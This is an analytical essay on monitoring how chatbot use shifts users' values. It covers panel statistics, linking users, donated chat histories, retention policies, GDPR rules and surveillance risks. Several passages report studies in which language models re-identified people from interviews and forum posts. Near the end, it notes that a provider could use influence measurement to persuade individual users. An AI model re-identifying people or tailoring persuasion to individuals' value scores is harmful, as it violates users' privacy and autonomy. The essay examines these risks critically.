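$$n_{\text{panel}}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[v_1+v_2-2\rho\sqrt{v_1v_2}\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

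people, where *v*<sub>1</sub> is *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>), *v*<sub>2</sub> is *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>), and *ρ* is the correlation between people's answers in the two periods. If the two shares are close, this is about 1 − *ρ* times the size of each separate sample. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting the rise from 20.0% to 20.5% takes about 20,000 people measured twice, instead of about 100,000 people in each period.

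In that panel, about 600 people switch from yes to no and 700 switch from no to yes. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 36, so a difference of 100 is larger than chance would usually produce. The panel also shows that 1,300 people changed their answers, whereas the average shows only the net change of 100.

The judge model's mistakes take away much of the advantage. If it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its mistakes in the two periods are unrelated, its labels in the two periods have a correlation of only about 0.54. The panel then needs about 69,000 people, compared with 150,000 per period for separate samples. Basing each label on several months of conversations would restore some of the advantage.

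Everyone in the panel must also write something relevant in both periods. If each user had a 50% chance of doing so in any given quarter, independently of other quarters, only 25% would do so in both periods, and the provider would have to enrol about 276,000 people. People who discuss such dilemmas once are probably more likely to do so again, which would reduce the number needed but also make the panel less typical of all users.

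A panel is most useful for finding out who changes most. Suppose the heaviest 10% of users account for the whole half-point rise. Their share must have risen by five points, and following about 700 of them would be enough to detect that, even with the judge's mistakes. The analyst should choose such groups by something measured at the start, such as hours of use, because picking the people with the largest changes would mostly select those the judge had mislabelled.

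Comparing users with themselves over time removes only the differences between users that stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals shift over months as they get older and their circumstances change. A panel therefore still needs a comparison group, such as users randomly assigned a different version of the chatbot.

### Recognising the same person

*Bistochastically private release of longitudinal data*, a 2025 paper on anonymisation, distinguishes repeated observations of mostly the same people (a panel) from a stream that new people keep joining. A chatbot's logs are a stream, so to turn part of them into a panel, the provider has to give each person a code, and every way of assigning the codes can go wrong.

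| What the code is based on | When one person gets several codes | When several people share a code | Privacy weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | They open a second account | A couple shares a login | The provider can look up the account holder |
| Browser cookie | They change device or clear their cookies | A family shares a computer | The cookie links all visits from that browser |
| Hashed IP address | Their address changes | A household or office shares a connection | An intruder may be able to recover the address |
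| A code that changes every month | Every month | As for the identifier behind it | What people write may link the old and new codes |

Hashing turns an IP address into a string of characters that looks random. But there are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match unless the provider mixes in a secret key.

When a linking error gives one person several codes, that person drops out of the panel, and those who remain may be unusual, for example because they never clear their cookies. When several people share a code, the panel can show changes that never happened. If Joanne writes mostly about her career and Mark mostly about family, and she writes most of their shared account's messages in January and he writes most of them in June, the "user" appears to have turned from career to family.

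WildChat identifies users by hashed IP addresses, which let researchers follow few people over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts 2.6 million users in a recent version, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. Some of these users are probably the same people with new IP addresses. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

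Account codes are the best choice for a panel because people log in to the same account on different devices. A provider can also apply them to logs it already has, as Microsoft did for *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They give the least protection against the provider, which knows whose account each code represents.

### Histories that users donate

Outside researchers can avoid the linking problem by asking people for their chat histories, because the conversations in an account are already linked. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The participants used their right of access under the EU's data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and received $5 for donating them. The collection contains about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants had most of these conversations before they knew about the study,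 so they had less reason to behave differently for the researchers.

GPT-4o labelled the conversations. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions or answered its follow-up questions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. ChatGPT's replies also began to sound more human, with expressions such as "I am glad", while users' language towards it changed little.

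These are large changes, but some of the measures could rise without people changing much. If 1% of someone's messages treat ChatGPT as a companion, the chance of at least one such message is about 40% in a month with 50 messages and 70% in a month with 120. The share of people who send at least one in a month would therefore rise if people chatted more. The average share of companion messages also rose, from 5.7% to 9.1%, so heavier use probably isn't the whole explanation. People can also follow more suggestions because the chatbot makes more of them.

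The mix of participants could change over time even in this dataset. The analysis covers almost three years, but the average participant had been active for about two, so the earliest months must contain fewer people. Comparing only people who were active in both periods would remove this problem.

The labels were also rough. In a check of 50 conversations, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 70% for topics to 83% for human-like language in ChatGPT's replies. It was 72% for the relationship between user and chatbot.

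In *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026), participants who uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories received a playful report on their year, modelled on Spotify's annual summaries, instead of money. They could delete anything first, and software removed names, places and contact details. The researchers kept only the analysis, which covered 82 US adults and 48,495 conversations.

A language model flagged 73% of the participants for relying too heavily on AI to manage their emotions or working lives. That figure is almost certainly too high, because the model gave every participant three "red flags", whether or not they had three problems. A facet with no option for "nothing notable" has the same fault. The model was also instructed to be "witty, slightly ruthless". A more interesting finding is that 94% of heavy users discussed existential or emotional themes, compared with 76%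 of all participants, but there were only 16 heavy users.

*AI-Wrapped* also can't show whether anyone changed, because it summarised each person's whole year at once. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) used a similar donation tool that does report trends over time, but it selected people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters and had more than 50 conversations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks, using a browser extension that prompted them to reflect after a conversation and again after related email activity.

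All these samples exclude many of the people a monitor would need to study. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which rules out anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon stopped using it. Their sample was 61% male and included four people aged 65 or over. In *AI-Wrapped*, 72% of participants were under 35. Some participants worried about being judged even though the researchers didn't keep their chats, and people with more to hide presumably never took part.

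Donated histories are also too few to detect a small shift. With a perfect judge and a correlation of 0.8, the smallest rise from 20% that a panel of 300 could detect is about four percentage points, eight times the half-point shift in the example. Karnam and colleagues' participants each had roughly 20 conversations a month, so if 5% were relevant to the question, each person would supply about one useful conversation a month.

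### Interviewing the same people again

A provider can also ask its users directly. Anthropic Interviewer is a tool that uses Claude to interview people and ask follow-up questions based on their answers. Anthropic reports that almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part in one study that used the tool.

Under Anthropic's terms for sessions on or after 23 March 2026, if someone takes part in more than one study, the company may analyse their answers together to learn how their views change over time. It may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude. Employees who need the answers for their work can read them, and Anthropic may share them with outside researchers or journalists, subject to each participant's choices.

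These interviews could fill one of the largest gaps in monitoring from logs, because people can say what matters to them even if they use Claude only for spreadsheets. But the interviews would need some fixed questions. If Claude asks different follow-up questions in the second interview, or a new model conducts it, people's answers may change for that reason alone. Interviewing people through the chatbot is also awkward when the aim is to learn whether the chatbot has influenced them. A standard questionnaire at the end would help with both problems.

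### Why a long record identifies people

Removing a name does little to protect someone who leaves many other clues. Suppose each detail in Joanne's record fits one user in ten and the details are unrelated. Six of them together fit one user in a million, which is one person in the invented example. Her record already has four such details: nursing, Leeds, an offer from Bristol, and a partner who wants to stay near his mother. Most of these fit fewer than one user in ten.

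Chat histories contain many such details. Karnam and colleagues found personal information in 35% of conversations, or about 160 conversations for the average participant. It was most often about locations, family or friends, and health.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how the risk grows with the amount people write. They used language models to match people's posts in a large Reddit film forum with the same people's posts in smaller ones. The models found the match 3% of the time when someone had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48% of the time when they had mentioned ten or more. In both cases, 90% of the proposed matches were correct.

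In the same paper, the researchers split 5,000 Reddit users' histories in two, leaving a one-year gap between the halves, and placed the later halves among 10,000 profiles. Language models matched the two halves for about a third of the users, and 99% of the matches they proposed were correct. If a provider gave everyone a new code each year but kept their conversations, an intruder who obtained the data could probably link many users' old and new codes.

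Reconnecting two pseudonyms doesn't reveal a name, but several studies have identified people or found their published work. The table gives the share of people for whom they succeeded.

| Study | Material | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 of Anthropic's interviews with scientists | 6 (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of the same set of interviews | 9 (27%) |
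| Wen and Li | All 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews | 43 (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews based on real people | 47–48% for the best models |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 users of the forum Hacker News | 226 (67%) |

The higher rates come from people who are unusually easy to find. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their professional profiles, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers for the test. The synthetic interviews were based on people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The 3.4% rate for all the interviews counts only matches the researchers could verify, so the true rate could be higher. A nurse who posts little online would be harder for a stranger to identify, but a colleague who knew about the job offer could identify the nurse without searching.

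Anthropic told Li that its redaction of the interviews was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", since the participants knew their answers would be public. That defence would not apply to a panel of ordinary users unless they had also agreed to publication.

A panel would also remove a safeguard that Anthropic relies on for its own research releases: drawing a new random sample for every study. The company writes that it would revisit its threat model if it "supported longitudinal research".

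### A design that keeps as little as possible

The following design is an illustration, and no provider has announced such a system. It is meant to measure how individual users' values change and to store almost nothing about those users.

1. The provider enrols users who agree to take part and gives each a random code. Only a program inside secure hardware can connect the code to the account.
2. At the end of each month, a judge model inside the hardware reads the user's conversations and answers the question about achievement with "yes", "no" or "not shown".
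3. The program stores the answer under the code and deletes its copy of the text.
4. After a year, it compares each person's first and latest clear answers. A change from no to yes counts as +1, a change from yes to no as −1, and no change as 0.
5. It adds up the changes, adds noise to the total and to the number of people compared, and divides one by the other. Only this average leaves the hardware.

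One person can change each of the two numbers by at most one. If the provider splits a privacy budget of ε = 1 equally between them, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. In a panel of 69,000, that is 0.004 percentage points, while the sampling error is about 0.15 points. Even if ten yearly results shared that budget, the noise would be about 0.04 points.

This is a far better tradeoff than publishing a monthly series, but it works only for large groups. With ten yearly results, the noise for a group of 500 heavy users would be almost six percentage points. To learn much about such a group, the provider would have to publish less often or accept a larger privacy budget.

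Opposite changes also cancel out in the average. The provider could instead publish noisy counts of the people who moved in each direction. This wouldn't need a larger privacy budget, since each person can be in only one of the two counts.

The design still exposes several things:

- While the study runs, the hardware holds a list of sensitive answers and a way to connect them to accounts. Anyone who broke into it could learn that Joanne's answer changed in March. Deleting the answers between the first and the latest would limit the damage.
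- More detailed scores would make people easier to single out. If the judge rated ten values from 1 to 5, a single month would have almost 10 million possible combinations, far more than the million users in the example. An intruder could score someone's public posts in the same way and look for the closest row, though the judge's mistakes would make such matches unreliable.
- The provider knows who enrolled, and it may still have the conversations in its ordinary logs. Deleting the program's copy does nothing about the original.

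Deleting the text also means the provider can't rescore old conversations if it discovers after two years that the judge misread sarcasm. To check the judge's accuracy, the provider would need a separate set of conversations from people who had agreed to let researchers read them. The law determines how long the provider may keep the scores and whether they count as personal data.

### Publishing an invented panel

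Researchers usually want to know more than an average. For example, they might want to know how many people changed their answer and later changed it back. *Continual Release of Differentially Private Synthetic Data from Longitudinal Data Collections* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms for publishing more detail without publishing anyone's history. The algorithms create a table of invented people and extend it each time the real participants report something new. The invented people's statistics resemble those of the real panel, and differential privacy protects the real participants.

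The algorithms preserve two kinds of statistics. One kind covers a fixed number of recent periods, such as the share of people whose answers over the past three months were "no, yes, yes". These statistics could distinguish a passing shift from one that lasted at least a few months. The other kind accumulates over the whole study, such as the share of people whose answer was yes in at least six months so far, and could show whether a growing number of people put achievement first for long stretches.

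Bun and colleagues proved that the errors are close to the smallest possible for these tasks, and tested the algorithms on data from a US Census Bureau survey that tracks people's incomes and use of public benefits. Conversations would be harder to analyze this way, because many people reveal nothing relevant in a given month. The synthetic data would also reproduce the judge's mistakes, so an analyst could find thousands of invented people who appeared to change their values and change back.

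A longer window also makes rare patterns harder to count. With one yes/no answer a month, there are eight possible patterns over three months and 4,096 over twelve. Since most people's values are stable, nearly all users would have one of a few patterns, and noise would swamp the counts for many of the others. Users whose values changed gradually or more than once would be among those with rare patterns.

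## Retention limits, consent and the law

To show that someone's values have changed over a year, a provider needs a record from the start of that year. Whether that record still exists depends on the provider's retention policy, the user's settings and what the user has deleted. EU law adds further limits, which are strictest for information about people's beliefs.

### How long providers keep conversations

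According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted Claude chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same period, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

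| Type of chat | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | As long as "reasonably necessary", and users can delete it at any time | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that human reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito | Not used to improve Claude | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
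| Shared for training or review | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Depends on the user's settings | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |
| Business | 30 days for the API, and until deleted in products that save chats | Set by the organisation on the larger plans | Separate terms may apply |

When Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. So at least one provider already keeps a model's judgement of a conversation for years after deleting the text, as a long-running values panel would need to do.

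Business data is harder to use. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the company to anonymise a customer's data for research only if the contract permits it. Some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic started keeping these customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it would miss the pattern. Such checks would also miss slow influence on values, but 30 days is far too short a period to detect it.

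A retention policy also can't guarantee deletion. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary, VentureBeat reported. A provider that stored value scores might likewise have to keep them longer than it promised, or hand them over.

### What happens to a one-year comparison

Suppose the monitoring program in the invented example of a million users can read each conversation for only 30 days. By December it can no longer read the January conversations, so it has no baseline unless it scored them at the time. The provider only has to keep the overall figure, 20.0%, for a repeated cross-section, but it has to keep a score for every person for a panel.

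Keeping the text for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because users choose what to delete. Suppose a million users each had one relevant conversation in January, and the provider waits until December to score them. By then, users have deleted 5% of the conversations that put achievement first and 8% of the others, perhaps because people are more likely to regret writing about their families. That leaves 190,000 conversations that put achievement first and 736,000 others, so the provider measures January's share as 20.5% instead of 20.0%. If the true share rose to 20.5% by December, the provider would find no change.

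Temporary chats can cause the opposite error. If 24,000 of the 800,000 people whose answer is no start using temporary chats for personal matters, and nobody else does, the share of yes answers among the remaining people rises to 20.5%, even though nobody's values have changed.

These choices are probably not random, since people have the most reason to hide conversations about faith, politics or a failing relationship. An analyst could check for some of the resulting bias without reading any conversations. Google keeps information about how often people use Gemini until they delete their accounts, so it could at least find out whether people who had disappeared from the values record were still using the chatbot.

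### Which uses need permission

Anthropic asks consumers to choose whether it may train models on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The company doesn't need this permission to analyse conversations flagged for safety. It can also "study user behavior" using conversations that people have rated, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). But it first removes the link to the user's ID, and it doesn't combine these conversations with the person's others, so it can't use them to follow the same people over time.

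For its outside research programme, Anthropic excluded business customers and drew the coding conversations only from consumers who had agreed to training.

Google asks for consent to use people's audio to improve its services, and for features such as Memory, which draws on past chats to personalise replies. For usage statistics and research that benefits the public, it relies instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but does require the company to weigh its interests against those of its users. Turning off Gemini's activity setting stops Google from training on a user's future chats unless the user sends feedback, but Gemini's settings don't control whether Google processes chats to create anonymised data.

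OpenAI says it doesn't use temporary chats to improve its models, but if a user saves one, their usual setting for model improvement applies to it.

Under policies like these, a provider could probably keep simple counts of users' values without asking for new consent. I don't think users would have meaningfully consented, though. Someone who lets a company use their chats to build a better model hasn't agreed to a yearly record of whether they put their career first.

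### Keeping value scores for research

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose, but allows longer storage for scientific research. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains when this exception applies in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, an organisation has to name an area of research, rather than refer vaguely to "research", and regularly review whether it still needs the data. A provider might therefore justify keeping scores for a ten-year study of chatbots' influence on values, but not keeping them only because they could be useful later.

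The draft lists six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge
- the potential to contribute something new.

A project with all six can presume that it qualifies, even if a company runs it for profit. In the draft's examples, an AI start-up qualifies when it studies bias in AI models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results, but a retailer studying its customers to improve its marketing does not. A values monitor that reported only to a provider's product managers would seem much closer to the retailer's study.

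People can normally ask an organisation to erase their data, but researchers may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing Joanne, the nurse with the job offer, from a panel of 69,000 people would barely affect the research, so she could probably insist on erasure.

### Special protection for beliefs

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exemption applies. Explicit consent is the most likely exemption for a values monitor. National or EU law can also authorise processing this data for research if that law includes suitable safeguards.

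This protection can apply even if a person hasn't stated a belief. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that it covers information that indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a partner's name that reveals sexual orientation. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule that required officials to publish such details. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. So if a judge model wrongly labels a copywriter's message "religious conviction", the label may have the same protection as a correct one.

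Putting a career ahead of family is probably not a philosophical belief in the legal sense, but a score for tradition based on what someone wrote about religious duty could easily reveal a religious belief. Storing both kinds of data together could bring all of it under the stricter rule, because the court treats a mixed dataset as sensitive when an organisation can't process the parts separately.

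Publishing only totals doesn't avoid the problem. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft, treats anonymisation as a use of personal data in its own right, which needs a legal basis and, for sensitive data, one of the exemptions. If a provider anonymises data as part of an existing activity and for the same purpose, the draft presumes that the activity's legal basis and exemption still apply. Answering Joanne's question and measuring her values seem to me like different purposes.

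### When a pseudonym is enough

Pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names.

Suppose a provider gives a university a file of monthly value scores labelled with random codes and keeps the list that links codes to accounts. The scores are personal data for the provider. They may be anonymous for the university if it is doing its own research and has no realistic way to identify anyone. If it only analyses the file on the provider's behalf, the scores are personal data for both. A contract that forbids identifying people can help, but the EDPB warns that the parties may change or ignore it. The court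 also held that an organisation collecting personal data must tell the people concerned who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them.

The draft's three tests, which Anthropic already applies to its research releases, would be hard for the university's file to pass:

- **No record isolation.** If the file rated ten values every month, almost every row would be unique.
- **No linkage.** The draft's examples of data likely to pass are survey answers without demographic details and bodily states that vary over time. Values change slowly, and people also reveal them in public posts, so someone could try to match the two.
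- **No inference.** A conclusion about a person fails this test only if it depends on that person's own data, so a guess about Joanne based on nurses in general is allowed. One way to check is to repeat the analysis without the person's records, much as in the definition of differential privacy.

Failing a test doesn't automatically make data personal, but the organisation must then investigate further. A noisy average over a million users should pass all three tests.

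Whether data is personal also depends on how an organisation uses it. The draft gives a dataset used to evaluate or influence a specific person as a clear case of personal data. A provider that used supposedly anonymous scores to decide how its chatbot should talk to Joanne could no longer call them anonymous.

Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

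### Changes to the law, and duties to monitor

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, its new definition of personal data would have limited the GDPR to organisations that could re-identify the person. That would have made it easier to share pseudonymous value scores. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that member states removed the new definition in a leaked draft from February 2026.

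Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The privacy group noyb objects that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current rules apply until the two agree on a law.

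EU law restricts manipulation more clearly than it requires anyone to measure it. The AI Act prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An unintended half-point shift in users' values could easily fall outside this ban. The act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice includes harmful manipulation among them. A provider could try to meet these duties by testing its models before release, without measuring its users' values.

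Researchers' access is similarly limited. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data only from online platforms and search engines that the Commission has formally designated as very large. Whether they can use the Act to study a chatbot therefore depends on the chatbot's legal status. Anthropic ran its outside research programme voluntarily, and its staff had the final say on what data to share.

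### Is measuring values a form of surveillance?

A values panel would record what each person cares about, based on conversations they may have thought were private. It's reasonable to call that surveillance, even if the provider's motives are good. Governments can request the records, employees can misuse them and criminals can steal them. People who know about the panel, including those who most need help, may also stop discussing difficult subjects with the chatbot.

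The more serious worry is that a provider could use the same tools to influence people. To detect influence, a provider scores users' values, gives random groups different versions of the chatbot and checks which version changed the scores. It could then deliberately release the version that changed them most. If it had scores for individuals, it could also choose a different argument for each person.

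One argument for measuring influence is that chatbots may influence people whether or not anyone measures it, and without measurement nobody would notice. Anthropic similarly argues that sharing no usage data "leaves the world navigating this technological change blind". Refusing to measure also protects users less than it might appear to, because a provider that holds the logs can easily score them whenever it likes.

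I find this reply convincing for totals, but much less convincing for individual records. Nobody needs to know Joanne's score to find out that a million users have moved by half a point. Stored scores are most useful to researchers after the text has gone, which is also when they add the most risk. If Joanne deletes her conversations but the provider keeps her scores, the provider still has information about her that it would otherwise have lost. Anthropic says its research analyses never examine any specific individual's behaviour, and a panel that scored her every month would be hard to reconcile with that.

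The reply also holds only if somebody outside the company learns the results. If a provider measures its influence and keeps the findings to itself, it gains a tool for persuasion and the public is no better informed.

### Consent, outside oversight and limits on use

A large provider would lose very little precision by asking for consent. The panel in the previous section needed about 276,000 people to enrol, roughly 0.03% of ChatGPT's estimated 900 million weekly users. The main problem is bias, because people who agree to have their values tracked may differ from those who refuse. Randomly assigning volunteers to two chatbot versions would still fairly test the versions' effects on those volunteers. The provider could then check whether anonymous totals for all users moved the same way.

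The EDPB's research draft allows people to consent to a broad area of research when its exact purposes aren't yet known, or to approve each project separately. Separate approval seems better for a study lasting years, because someone willing to answer questions about achievement might object when the researchers add questions about religion. But each new request gives people another chance to leave, and those whose values have changed may be more likely to take it.

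Consent doesn't protect people from a company that later changes its policy. Google currently doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads, and says it will tell them if that changes. A similar promise about value scores would be useful, but it would be stronger if the provider couldn't open individual records on its own. Anthropic is building a similar system for businesses. They will be able to store their data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. For a consumer panel, a university or another independent body could hold the keys, approve each analysis and publish the results. It would need the power to publish findings the provider disliked.

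Monitoring is meant to help providers correct a model's influence on users' values, but this is also the hardest use of the results to regulate. If a provider finds that a new model has led users to value achievement more, it will probably want to retrain the model, and someone will have to decide how much weight its replies should give to careers and families. A workable rule would let the provider change the model for everyone if it explained the change publicly, but forbid it from adjusting replies to individual users because of their scores.
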